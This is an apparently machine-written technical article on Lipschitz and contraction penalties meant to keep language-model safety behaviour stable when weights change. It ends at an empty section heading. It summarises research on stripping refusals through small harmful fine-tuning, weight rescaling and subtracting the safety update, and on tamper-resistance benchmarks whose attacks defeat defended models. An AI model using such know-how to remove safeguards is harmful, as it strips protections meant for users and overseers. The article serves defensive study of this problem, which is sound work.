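# Lipschitz and contraction penalties for keeping learned behaviour stable when a network's weights change

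## What it means for behaviour to be stable when weights change

A neural network computes its output from an input and a set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and later changes to them can change what the network does. Developers can limit these changes in behaviour by adding a Lipschitz or contraction penalty to the training objective. A Lipschitz penalty grows with how strongly the network responds to a small change, here mostly a change in its weights. A contraction penalty acts on the rate at which a repeated computation pulls nearby starting points together. Both ideas are older than language models, but much of the current interest in them comes from work on language models, because a model that refuses harmful requests at release may stop refusing after someone else trains it a little more.

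### How fine-tuning adds safety behaviour and removes it

A developer first trains a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then trains it further on a smaller dataset to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. This second step is called fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning can undo the refusals it produced. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 US cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Between ten and a hundred examples were also enough for Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. Ordinary datasets without harmful content, such as Alpaca, weakened both models' refusals too, though less, so a developer can cause this damage by accident.

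Qi and colleagues write fine-tuning as a search for an update $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer the model should learn to give to the user's message $u_i$ under the standing instructions $s_i$. The earlier safety training affects this expression only through the starting point $\theta$. No term preserves the refusals, so they persist only if the update happens not to change them.

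It is still partly unclear why so little data is enough. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes one explanation from Jain and colleagues (2023): fine-tuning mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that are still there, and a few samples of further fine-tuning can bring those capabilities back. This matters most for models with public weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that their safeguards are much easier to remove than those of models that a company keeps on its own servers.

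### Measuring the response

Write the network as $f(x;\theta)$, with $x$ the input, $\theta$ the vector of all $T$ weights and $f$ a vector of $c$ outputs. In a language model the outputs are scores for the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). A weight perturbation is any change $\Delta\theta$ to a trained network's weights, whether it comes from random noise, from compression or from more training. The parameter Jacobian $J$ is the $c \times T$ matrix of derivatives $\partial f_i/\partial\theta_j$ at a given input, and for a small perturbation

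$$f(x;\theta+\Delta\theta) - f(x;\theta) \approx J\,\Delta\theta.$$

The local parameter Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to weight change that a vanishingly small weight perturbation can produce. It equals the largest singular value of $J$. The factorization $J = U\Sigma V^\top$ shows why. $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect, and $\Sigma$ stretches along the axes by the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. If a weight change of length 1 has coordinates $a_1, a_2, \dots$ along the columns of $V$, then $\sum_i a_i^2 = 1$ and the output change has squared length $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 a_i^2$. This is at most $\sigma_1^2$, and it reaches that value when the whole weight change lies along the first column of $V$. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) uses this identity and estimates $\sigma_1$ with finite differences,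 since a matrix with millions of columns is too large to decompose.

Over a whole region of weight space, the parameter Lipschitz constant is the smallest $K$ for which $\|f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta')\| \le K\|\theta-\theta'\|$ holds for every pair of points in the region. When the region is the whole range of weights that the network may take, this is the global constant. No local constant inside the region can exceed it; *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) states the same inequality for inputs. Global constants exist but tend to be useless in practice. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves one for feedforward networks whose weights all lie between $-B$ and $B$, with $B \ge 1$ and inputs between $-1$ and 1. If one measures changes by their largest entry, the constant is at most

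$$(2\,C\,B\,d_{\max})^{L}\, n,$$

where $C \ge 1$ bounds the slope of the nonlinear step between layers, $d_{\max}$ is the greatest layer width, $L$ the number of hidden layers and $n$ the number of weights. For three hidden layers of width 100, with inputs and outputs of the same width and $B = C = 1$, this comes to about $3 \times 10^{11}$. Such a bound is true and rules out almost nothing. A penalty that is to have any grip on an actual model has to work with the local constant, and it gives up any promise about weights far away.

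Training minimises a loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \ell(f(x;\theta), y)$, a single number that measures how far the output is from a target $y$. By the chain rule $\nabla\mathcal{L} = J^\top \nabla_f \ell$, and therefore $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\| \le \sigma_1 \|\nabla_f \ell\|$. The gradient norm is the sensitivity of the loss in the direction that changes it fastest. It is zero at any smooth minimum, even if $\sigma_1$ is large there. Two losses matter for safety. The alignment loss is computed on examples of the behaviour that the developer wants to keep, and the harmful loss on examples of harmful behaviour. A model can be at a minimum of its alignment loss while the gradient of its harmful loss is large, and harmful fine-tuning uses that gradient to reduce the harmful loss.

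Curvature is how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the weights move. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are the curvatures along its eigenvectors. At a minimum of the loss, a weight perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ raises it by at most about $\tfrac12 \lambda_{\max}\varepsilon^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. For the squared error $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ of a single output that fits its target exactly, the Hessian is $J^\top J$, so $\lambda_{\max} = \sigma_1^2$ and the loss curves most in the direction where the output responds most strongly.

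*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) restates a result for very wide networks about the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights. As the width $n$ grows, the size of the Jacobian stays bounded by a constant, while its Lipschitz constant, which bounds the curvature of the outputs, falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The outputs of such a network can therefore still respond to changes in its weights, but the rate of response hardly varies from one setting of the weights to another.

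### Sensitivity to inputs is a separate quantity

In most of the literature, a network's Lipschitz constant is the worst-case response of the output to a small change in the input $x$, with the weights $\theta$ fixed, as in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026). This is easy to confuse with sensitivity to changes in the weights, mainly because there is a finding about safety that concerns sensitivity to inputs.

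In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on synthetic instructions, some marked as unsafe, and then fine-tuned them to give a null response to the unsafe ones. They measured the local input constant for each prompt as the length of the gradient, with respect to $x$, of the model's most confident output score. Safety fine-tuning lowered this constant on unsafe prompts and raised it on safe ones. The drop was larger for direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, than for plain training on the better answers. Jain and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because the right answers to unsafe prompts hardly vary, so the output need not vary much with the prompt. They also found that models with a larger drop were harder to trick with adversarial prompts.

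None of this bears on weight changes. Consider $f = wx + b$ with $w = 0$. The output is $b$ for every input, like a model that gives the same refusal to every prompt, so the Lipschitz constant with respect to the input is zero. But the parameter Jacobian is $(x, 1)$, whose length is at least 1, so a small change to $b$ or $w$ can change the output. If anything, the rest of the paper's results suggest fragility. Safety fine-tuning made only a minimal change $\Delta W$ to certain weight matrices. When Jain and colleagues added larger multiples of $\Delta W$ to the weights from before safety fine-tuning, the model separated safe from unsafe prompts more strongly. Subtracting $\Delta W$ from the fine-tuned weights is also a weight perturbation, and it restores those matrices to what they were before the model learned to refuse.

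### One function, many sets of weights

Take the smallest network with two layers, $f = w_2 w_1 x$, at $x = 1$. Its parameter Jacobian is $(w_2, w_1)$, with length $\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$. The weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both give $f = x$, so no experiment with inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Their responses to weight changes differ a good deal:

| | weights (1, 1) | weights (10, 0.1) |
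|---|---|---|
| output at $x = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| derivative with respect to the input | 1 | 1 |
| length of the parameter Jacobian | 1.41 | about 10 |
| largest curvature of $\tfrac12(f-1)^2$ | 2 | about 100 |
| output after adding 0.1 to $w_2$ | 1.1 | 2 |

Whether the parameter Lipschitz constant is low therefore depends on both the function and the weights used to represent it. Among all pairs with product 1, the balanced pair $(1, 1)$ has the shortest Jacobian. A penalty on the Jacobian's length would move the weights from $(10, 0.1)$ towards this pair, reducing the constant by a factor of seven without changing any output. The reduction still helps because noise of a fixed size then does less damage, as the last row shows. But anyone who holds the balanced weights can restore the sensitive version by multiplying one weight by ten and dividing the other by ten, which also leaves every output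 unchanged.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved the general form of this for networks with rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying the weights of one layer by $\alpha > 0$ and dividing those of the next by $\alpha$ leaves the function the same, but multiplies the gradient with respect to the first layer by $1/\alpha$ and with respect to the second by $\alpha$. From any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, a suitable $\alpha$ therefore gives an equivalent minimum whose largest curvature is as large as one likes. The paper was arguing against the belief that flat minima generalise better to new data, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) still cites the result against that belief, but the algebra holds whatever the reason for wanting flatness. Transformers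 can be rescaled in the same way wherever two weight matrices multiply with nothing nonlinear between them, as the value and output matrices of an attention layer do. Some defences deliberately use equivalent weights to make later training slow.

One remedy is to measure changes relative to the size of the weights. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies a layer's curvature by the squared length of its weights. In the example, the curvature along $w_1$ alone is $w_2^2$, so the product is $w_1^2 w_2^2$, which equals 1 for both pairs. The choice of norm also affects how the constant depends on network width. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) builds on a bound for the loss's Lipschitz constant that stops growing with width when a mean-normalised norm replaces the ordinary one. A reported constant therefore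 means little without the norm and the weights used to compute it.

### Contraction, inside the network and in training

A map $g$ is a contraction if there is a number $\rho < 1$, called the contraction factor, such that $\|g(u) - g(v)\| \le \rho\|u - v\|$ for every pair of points $u$ and $v$. Applying $g$ $k$ times shrinks the distance between two points to at most $\rho^k$ of its original value. With $\rho = 0.9$, fifty applications leave at most about half a per cent of the distance. Work on stable behaviour applies this idea to two quite different maps.

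In the network's internal computation, the points are vectors of activations, the weights stay fixed, and $g$ is a layer or one time step of a recurrent network (a network that feeds its state back into itself). Contraction shrinks a disturbance as it moves toward the output. A weight change in an early layer disturbs the input to later layers, so contraction in those layers can reduce its effect, but it doesn't help with changes in the last layer. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* applies a similar analysis to residual networks, where each of $K$ layers adds a correction, scaled by $\alpha$, to its input. A disturbance grows by a factor of at most $1 + C\alpha$ per layer for some constant $C$. With $\alpha = 1/K$, the total growth factor stays below $e^C$ at any depth, which limits growth but doesn't guarantee contraction.

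In training, each point is a full set of weights, and $g$ is one step of gradient descent, $\theta \mapsto \theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, with learning rate $\eta$. If the loss is quadratic with curvatures between $\mu > 0$ and $\lambda$, the step has contraction factor $\max(|1-\eta\mu|, |1-\eta\lambda|)$. The condition number $\lambda/\mu$ limits how small the choice of $\eta$ can make this factor. A defender wants strong contraction inside the network, but not in gradient descent on the harmful loss, because a step that contracts strongly towards low harmful loss works well for the attacker.

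The two-weight network shows how this relates to the Lipschitz constant. Suppose we train it towards a slightly different target. To first order, each step of gradient descent on the squared error multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta\|J\|^2$. With $\eta = 0.005$, the error falls by 1 per cent per step from $(1, 1)$ and by half from $(10, 0.1)$. A low constant therefore slows training at a given learning rate, but raising $\eta$ to 0.25 makes the error halve at each step from the balanced weights too.

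### Three claims about stability

A claim that a model keeps its behaviour when its weights change may mean any of three things. Local stability means that every weight perturbation shorter than some radius changes the outputs on the relevant prompts only a little. Slow harmful training means that the harmful loss falls slowly under a stated optimiser, learning rate and dataset. Tamper resistance means that a determined person who has the weights and is free to choose any method and settings cannot remove the behaviour with acceptable effort or expense and still have a useful model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the aim of tamper-resistant fine-tuning as making the removal of safeguards take effort closer to full retraining than to a few training steps.

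Local stability does not guarantee the other two. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters along random directions, scaled layer by layer to the size of the weights, and counted how many of 80 harmful prompts the models failed to refuse. The refusal rate stayed level throughout a region around the original weights and then fell almost all at once, a pattern they named the safety basin. One of the four models was Llama-2-7B-chat, whose refusals Qi and colleagues had removed with a handful of examples. Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful data moves a model out of its basin.

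Random directions are also a mild test. For a random perturbation of unit length, the average squared output change is, to first order, the sum of the squared singular values divided by $T$, which is at most $c\,\sigma_1^2/T$. With 7 billion weights and 32,000 possible tokens, a typical random direction changes the next-token scores by at most about 0.2 per cent as much as the worst direction does. The direction of harmful fine-tuning is not random, and *AsFT* (2025) reports that the safe region extends much further along the line from unaligned to aligned weights than along harmful directions. The basin is still relevant to fine-tuning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that models that score higher on Peng and colleagues' measure of average safety in the neighbourhood need more harmful data before their alignment breaks.

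Slowing down harmful training does not make a model tamper-resistant, since the person doing the training sets the learning rate and can try again. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred. *TamperBench* itself tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials of different settings for each pairing, and counted only results in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. At least one attack raised each model's harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, including the five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained with added defences.

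## Measuring how strongly outputs respond to weight changes

Local stability depends only on how the outputs respond to small changes from the current weights, so anyone with a trained model can check it without attacking the model. Evans and Tanner do this for classifiers. They use the parameter Lipschitz constant and the network's confidence in its answer to calculate a size below which no weight change can alter that answer.

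### From a margin to a safe distance

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Its margin on an input $x$ is the lead of the correct class $t$ over the best of the others:

$$\gamma(x;\theta) = f_t(x;\theta) - \max_{i\neq t} f_i(x;\theta).$$

If the correct class scores 5 and the other two score 3 and 1, the margin is 5 − 3 = 2. The margin is negative when the network picks the wrong class. It applies in the same way to a language model that always picks the highest-scoring next token, with tokens in place of classes.

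Suppose now that a weight perturbation $\Delta\theta$ makes the network prefer another class $w$. Write $\Delta_t$ and $\Delta_w$ for the changes in the two scores. Class $t$ led class $w$ by at least $\gamma$ and has lost that lead, so $\Delta_w - \Delta_t \ge \gamma$. Any two numbers satisfy $(a-b)^2 \le 2(a^2+b^2)$, and therefore

$$\gamma^2 \le (\Delta_w-\Delta_t)^2 \le 2(\Delta_w^2+\Delta_t^2) \le 2\,\|\Delta f\|^2 \le 2L^2\|\Delta\theta\|^2,$$

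where $\Delta f$ is the change in the whole vector of scores and $L$ is the parameter Lipschitz constant. Taking roots gives the bound:

$$\gamma \le \sqrt2\, L\,\|\Delta\theta\|.$$

A weight perturbation shorter than $\gamma/(\sqrt2 L)$ cannot change the network's answer. The $\sqrt2$ appears because the smallest output change that closes the gap between the top two scores lowers the higher one and raises the lower one by equal amounts. Moving scores of 5 and 3 to 4 and 4 changes the output by a length of 1.41, while raising only the 3 to 5 changes it by 2. Li and colleagues proved the corresponding inequality for input changes in 2019, and *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) restates it with the same factor. Evans and Tanner adapted the proof to weights.

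The safe distance depends on the ratio of the margin $\gamma$ to $L$. Dividing every score by ten just before the output doesn't change the network's answers, but it divides both $\gamma$ and $L$ by ten, so the ratio stays the same. A low $L$ is therefore weak evidence of stability unless the margin is also known. A penalty on $L$ can lower it just by shrinking the scores, without making the network more stable.

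### The exact answer for a single layer

For changes confined to one layer, Evans and Tanner also derive the smallest weight change that produces a prescribed set of new scores. Let $z$ be the vector that enters the layer and $W$ its weight matrix, so that the layer computes $Wz$ and passes it on. To get the new scores, one works backwards through the later layers to the vector they would have to receive. Call the difference between that vector and the present $Wz$ the required shift $m$. The change $\Delta W$ must satisfy $\Delta W z = m$, and the smallest matrix that does so, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

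$$\Delta W^* = \frac{m z^\top}{\|z\|^2}, \qquad \|\Delta W^*\| = \frac{\|m\|}{\|z\|}.$$

Every other solution equals this one plus a matrix $Q$ with $Qz = 0$. The two parts are orthogonal, so adding $Q$ can only increase the Frobenius norm. For several inputs at once, the pseudoinverse of the matrix of layer inputs replaces $z^\top/\|z\|^2$. The rank of $\Delta W^*$ is at most the number of inputs whose answers change, so a low-rank update can change a few answers and leave the other specified ones unchanged.

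In the last layer, the scores $Wz$ must shift by a length of at least $\gamma/\sqrt2$ to close the gap between the two classes. A unit change in $W$ shifts the scores by at most $\|z\|$, so $L = \|z\|$ for this layer and the margin bound is $\gamma/(\sqrt2\|z\|)$. The exact formula gives the same value for the smallest weight change that brings the two classes level.

The exact formula and the margin bound differ for earlier layers. The exact formula requires the later layers to be invertible, at least near their current values. Rectified linear units and pooling discard information, so with them the formula often gives only an upper bound on the smallest change. There is also no closed formula for changing several layers at once, though the paper proves that letting more layers change never increases the smallest total change. The margin bound has none of these restrictions, and it covers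 changes to all the weights together, as in most fine-tuning.

A bound this general could be too loose to be useful, because in the worst case the layers' constants multiply and $L$ grows exponentially with depth. Evans and Tanner compared the bound with the smallest single-layer change on small networks. That change was largest in the first layer, dropped sharply in the second, rose slowly with depth and fell again in the last. The bound never exceeded it and followed nearly the same slope. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) bounds the change in margin by multiplying the norms of all the layers after the altered one. Evans and Tanner consider this earlier bound much less precise, because it assumes the worst case at every layer separately.

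### Estimating the constant by power iteration

To use the bound one needs a value for $L$. Evans and Tanner take the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the parameter Jacobian $J$ at the trained weights, and estimate it without ever writing $J$ down:

1. Switch the network to evaluation mode, which turns off the random parts of training and freezes the normalisation statistics. Draw a random direction $v$ in weight space and scale it to length 1.
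2. Run the network at the weights $\theta + \varepsilon v$ and $\theta - \varepsilon v$, and compute the finite difference $u = \dfrac{f(x;\theta+\varepsilon v) - f(x;\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$. This is approximately $Jv$, the response of the outputs to a step along $v$.
3. Return to $\theta$, hold $u$ fixed, and form the single number $\langle f(x;\theta), u\rangle$. Its gradient in the weights, which ordinary backpropagation supplies, is $J^\top u$.
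4. Scale this gradient to length 1, take it as the new $v$, and go back to step 2.

After $K$ rounds, the length of $u$ estimates $\sigma_1$. About ten rounds with $\varepsilon$ near 0.001 gave stable estimates. Each round takes two forward passes for the finite difference, plus one forward and one backward pass for the gradient. The procedure also works for a subset of the weights, such as one layer, if $v$ is nonzero only there.

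The iteration converges because each round multiplies $v$ by $J^\top J$. If $v$ has coordinates $a_1, a_2, \dots$ along the columns of $V$ in the factorization $J = U\Sigma V^\top$, one round turns each $a_i$ into $\sigma_i^2 a_i$ before rescaling. After $k$ rounds, the ratio $a_2/a_1$ has been multiplied by $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^{2k}$. If $\sigma_2$ is 80 per cent of $\sigma_1$, ten rounds reduce this ratio to about 1 per cent of its starting value. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are almost equal, $v$ stays a mixture of the first two directions for a long time, but this matters little because any mixture of them produces nearly the same response.

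Even with millions of weights, the number of outputs limits how many directions the iteration has to search. A network with ten classes has a Jacobian with ten rows, and so at most ten nonzero singular values. The first backward pass removes all other directions from $v$. With so few classes, one could also check the estimate exactly by computing the ten rows in ten backward passes and finding the largest eigenvalue of the $10\times10$ matrix $JJ^\top$. A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens, so the iteration takes much less work than this exact calculation.

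Step 2 uses a finite difference for convenience. *Adversarial Estimation of Topological Dimension with Harmonic Score Maps* (2023) had already paired finite differences with backpropagation, in five rounds, to measure sensitivity to inputs. Automatic differentiation can also compute $Jv$ exactly. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) uses it to measure how one update of a model's repeatedly updated internal state responds to changes in that state; after ten rounds, 98.6 per cent of 1,100 estimates met the paper's convergence test. Evans and Tanner prefer finite differences for simplicity and robustness. The step size $\varepsilon$ should be small enough to avoid switching rectified linear units on or off, which would mix two different slopes, but large enough that rounding errors don't dominate the difference. If only one layer changes and no unit switches, the outputs are a linear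 function of that layer's weights, so the finite difference is exact apart from rounding.

*Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* (2022) notes that power iteration approaches $\sigma_1$ from below, because a matrix applied to a vector of length 1 never gives a vector longer than the largest singular value. Stopping early can therefore make the estimate of $L$ too low and the safe distance too long. Evans and Tanner found that estimates from different random starts differed by less than 0.2 per cent, which suggests that the shortfall was small in their tests.

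### Random directions miss the worst one

Changing the weights in a handful of random directions and recording how far the outputs move gives an estimate of the average squared response, $(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots)/T$ for a network with $T$ weights. This takes less computation because it needs no backward pass, but it doesn't estimate the worst squared response, $\sigma_1^2$. The average is far below the worst case in image classifiers as well as language models, so random directions understate how strongly the outputs of either can respond.

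ResNet18, a standard image classifier, has about 11 million weights. With ten classes, its typical response to a weight change in a random direction is at most about 0.1 per cent of its response to the worst direction. The largest response among a thousand random directions will usually still be below 0.2 per cent of the worst. The chance that a random direction has at least a tenth of its length along the worst direction is smaller than $e^{-55{,}000}$.

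Researchers who study the loss instead of the outputs draw the same distinction. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) defines average-case and worst-case sharpness, which, without the paper's optional rescaling by weight size, are

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\rho^2 I)}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta+\delta)-\mathcal{L}(\theta) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta+\delta)-\mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

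At a minimum of the loss, the average and the maximum are roughly $\tfrac12\rho^2\sum_i\lambda_i$ and $\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures. The symbol $\rho$ has a different meaning in each. In the average, it is the size of the noise on each weight, so the whole perturbation has length about $\rho\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of weights. For a ResNet18, this is about 3,300 times $\rho$. In the maximum, $\rho$ is the length of the whole perturbation. Comparing the two at equal perturbation lengths therefore requires dividing the average by $T$.

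The gap between worst-case and random weight changes also appears in practice. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network on its loss at the worst nearby weights, usually moves the weights a distance of 0.05 or 0.10. *Efficient Generalization Improvement Guided by Random Weight Perturbation* (2022) replaced the worst direction with a random one and found that the distance had to be orders of magnitude larger to help. For language models, *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) used gradient ascent on the loss to search for a bad direction, with its length set to match the random perturbations used for comparison. Most random directions were harmless, but in every model, every capability tested collapsed after a short distance along the bad direction.

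### Pruning a ResNet18

Evans and Tanner tested the bound on pruning, which compresses a network by setting its smallest weights to zero. They used one image and a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They had deliberately trained this network to change some of its answers once pruned. Before pruning, the image had a margin of 2.55 and $L$ was about 564, so the safe distance was $2.55/(\sqrt2\times564)$, or about 0.0032. The table gives their measurements as printed.

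| weights removed | length of the change | $\sqrt2\,L\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$ | margin after pruning | answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 | same |
| 11% | 0.0168 | 5.40 | 2.55 | same |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 | same |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 | same |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 | changed |

At 10 per cent, the third column is below 2.55, so the bound rules out a change of answer. From 11 per cent on it no longer does, but the answer did not change until 17 per cent.

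The row for 11 per cent contains an error. With $L = 563.34$ and a length of 0.0168, the third column should be about 13.4, not the printed 5.40. The length is probably the misprint, because removing more weights can only make the change longer, and the row for 12 per cent has a length of 0.0135. A length of 0.0068 would give 5.40 and fit between its neighbours. Both 0.0168 and 0.0068 exceed 0.0032, so the conclusion for that row doesn't change.

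The bound looks fairly tight when judged by the share of weights removed, 10 per cent against 17, but it is much looser when judged by the length of the weight change. The answer changed at a length between 0.0726 and 0.0914, which is 23 to 29 times the safe distance. The two measures differ so much because pruning starts with the smallest weights, and the length of the change grew about 46-fold between 10 and 17 per cent.

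A factor in the twenties is still small compared with the gap between the worst direction and random ones. To first order, random noise of length 0.0914 would typically shift this margin by about 0.02 at most, whereas pruning of the same length shifted it by 5.38. Testing the network with random noise alone would have given no warning of the damage from pruning. The network's training must account for some of this damage. Pruning an ordinary network would probably do less damage at the same length, which would make the bound even more conservative.

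Proving that the 10 per cent threshold holds requires an $L$ that is valid at every point between the old weights and the new ones, but power iteration measures the response only at the old ones. The threshold, which Evans and Tanner call provable, is therefore not strictly proven. For the answer to change at 10 per cent, the true constant would have to exceed about 890 somewhere between the old and new weights, nearly 60 per cent more than the estimate. This seems unlikely over so short a distance, but the measurement does not rule it out. Finding regions of weights where a constant provably holds is a separate problem.

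The distance is short. One SAM step of 0.05 is about 16 times as long, and the weights of a ResNet18 can have a total length of about 80, according to *Efficient Generalization Improvement Guided by Random Weight Perturbation*. The distance also applies to only one image, since each image has its own margin and $L$. Covering many inputs is easier when fewer weights can change. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) uses margins to certify combinations of edits to the output layer of GPT-2, an early language model. The certified combinations left the predictions unchanged in all 23,735 contexts examined.

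### Low-rank compression of Phi-2

Evans and Tanner also applied both calculations to Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft with 32 layers. They changed the weights by low-rank compression, which sets all but the $k$ largest singular values of a weight matrix to zero. In each layer, they compressed one matrix, whose rank can be at most 2,560.

The later layers of such a model cannot be inverted exactly, so the single-layer formula does not apply directly. Evans and Tanner replaced those layers with a linear approximation at the current weights, which assumes that roughly the same units stay active. By this estimate, late layers such as layer 30 tolerate less change than early ones, and actual compression showed the same trend. On the validation examples they considered, the linear estimate suggested that compression to a rank of about 1,900 would leave the outputs unchanged. The margin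 bound was more conservative, permitting compression only to about 2,100.

The more general method allows 460 of 2,560 singular values to be discarded instead of 660. This apparently small difference can't be compared directly with the much larger factor of 23 to 29 for ResNet18, because the ResNet18 figure compares the bound with an observed change of answer, while the Phi-2 figures compare two calculations. Ranks are also a poor guide to lengths unless the discarded singular values are known. Evans and Tanner describe the linear estimate as a tool for sensitivity analysis and warn against treating it as a formal certificate. The estimate doesn't limit how far the true outputs can depart from the linear approximation once units begin to switch, so the figure of 1,900 could be too optimistic.

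## Turning weight sensitivity into a training penalty

To make a network less sensitive to weight changes, a developer adds a term to the training objective that grows with that sensitivity. Gradient descent then has to balance this term against the ordinary loss. An output penalty grows with the difference between the network's outputs before and after a small weight perturbation. A gradient-norm penalty grows with the length of one loss's gradient with respect to the weights. Both penalised quantities are already derivatives, or close to it, so gradient descent needs second derivatives, though finite differences avoid most of the computation these require.

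### Penalising the change in outputs

Draw a vector $v$ with one independent standard Gaussian number for each of the $T$ weights. The output penalty for an input $x$ is

$$R_{\text{out}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_v\left\| \frac{f(x;\theta+\varepsilon v)-f(x;\theta)}{\varepsilon}\right\|^2 .$$

For small $\varepsilon$ the fraction is approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is the parameter Jacobian. Since $\mathbb{E}[v_jv_k]$ is 1 when $j=k$ and 0 otherwise,

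$$\mathbb{E}\|Jv\|^2=\sum_{j,k}(J^\top J)_{jk}\,\mathbb{E}[v_jv_k]=\sum_j (J^\top J)_{jj}=\|J\|_F^2=\sum_i\sigma_i^2 .$$

The Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J$. We can estimate its square with two forward passes, without constructing $J$ explicitly.

Hua, Li and colleagues do this calculation for noise on a network's inputs in *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022), and they also keep the next term. Translated to weights, the extra term for a single output with Hessian $H$ is $\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\left(\mathrm{tr}(H)^2+2\|H\|_F^2\right)$. Their printed coefficient is smaller than this, and the two-weight network $f=w_2w_1$ shows that it is too small. At weights $(1,1)$, the change in output divided by $\varepsilon$ is $v_1+v_2+\varepsilon v_1v_2$, whose expected square is $2+\varepsilon^2$.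 Their formula would give $2+\varepsilon^2/2$, an error that matters little when $\varepsilon$ is small.

Random directions of length 1 understate the worst response, but $v$ has a length of about $\sqrt T$, which turns the average squared response into the sum of all the $\sigma_i^2$. That sum is never smaller than $\sigma_1^2$. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) gives both sides of the relation, for input Jacobians:

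$$\frac{\|J\|_F^2}{\operatorname{rank}(J)}\;\le\;\sigma_1^2\;\le\;\|J\|_F^2 .$$

That paper penalises the Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ because the gradient of $\sigma_1$ would require a singular value decomposition. The Frobenius norm is a loose upper bound on $\sigma_1$, and can be up to 3.2 times as large with ten classes and up to 179 times as large with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A lower penalty also doesn't guarantee a lower $\sigma_1$. If the singular values go from $(3,3,3)$ to $(5,0,0)$, the penalty $\|J\|_F^2$ falls from 27 to 25 while $\sigma_1$ rises from 3 to 5.

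Hua and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the average response doesn't necessarily lower the Lipschitz constant. They still prefer random noise, because worst-case input noise is rare in real data and training against it tends to reduce accuracy on clean inputs. This argument is weaker for weights, because harmful fine-tuning doesn't move them in a random direction. A developer could penalise $\sigma_1$ itself by using power iteration to find $v$, but each training step would then need several more passes through the network.

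A single random $v$ gives a noisy estimate. If only one singular value is nonzero, the standard deviation of $\|Jv\|^2$ is 1.4 times its mean; with ten equal ones it is 0.45 times the mean. Training averages this noise over thousands of steps, and *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024), which estimates input Jacobians in the same way, found one sample at a time enough in practice. Backpropagation through both evaluations then gives the gradient of the penalty for that sample:

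$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\,\bigl(J(\theta+\varepsilon v)-J(\theta)\bigr)^\top\,\frac{f(x;\theta+\varepsilon v)-f(x;\theta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The second derivative still appears, as the difference of two Jacobians divided by $\varepsilon$, but ordinary software can compute it without special code. The evaluation at $\theta$ is already part of training, so the penalty roughly doubles the computation in each training step.

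Penalties of this form on actual weights are rare. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) adds $\|\partial_W f\|^2$, where $W$ denotes the inner weights, to the training loss and analyses how this term changes the gradient. Its experiments use synthetic data.

### Penalising the gradient of a loss

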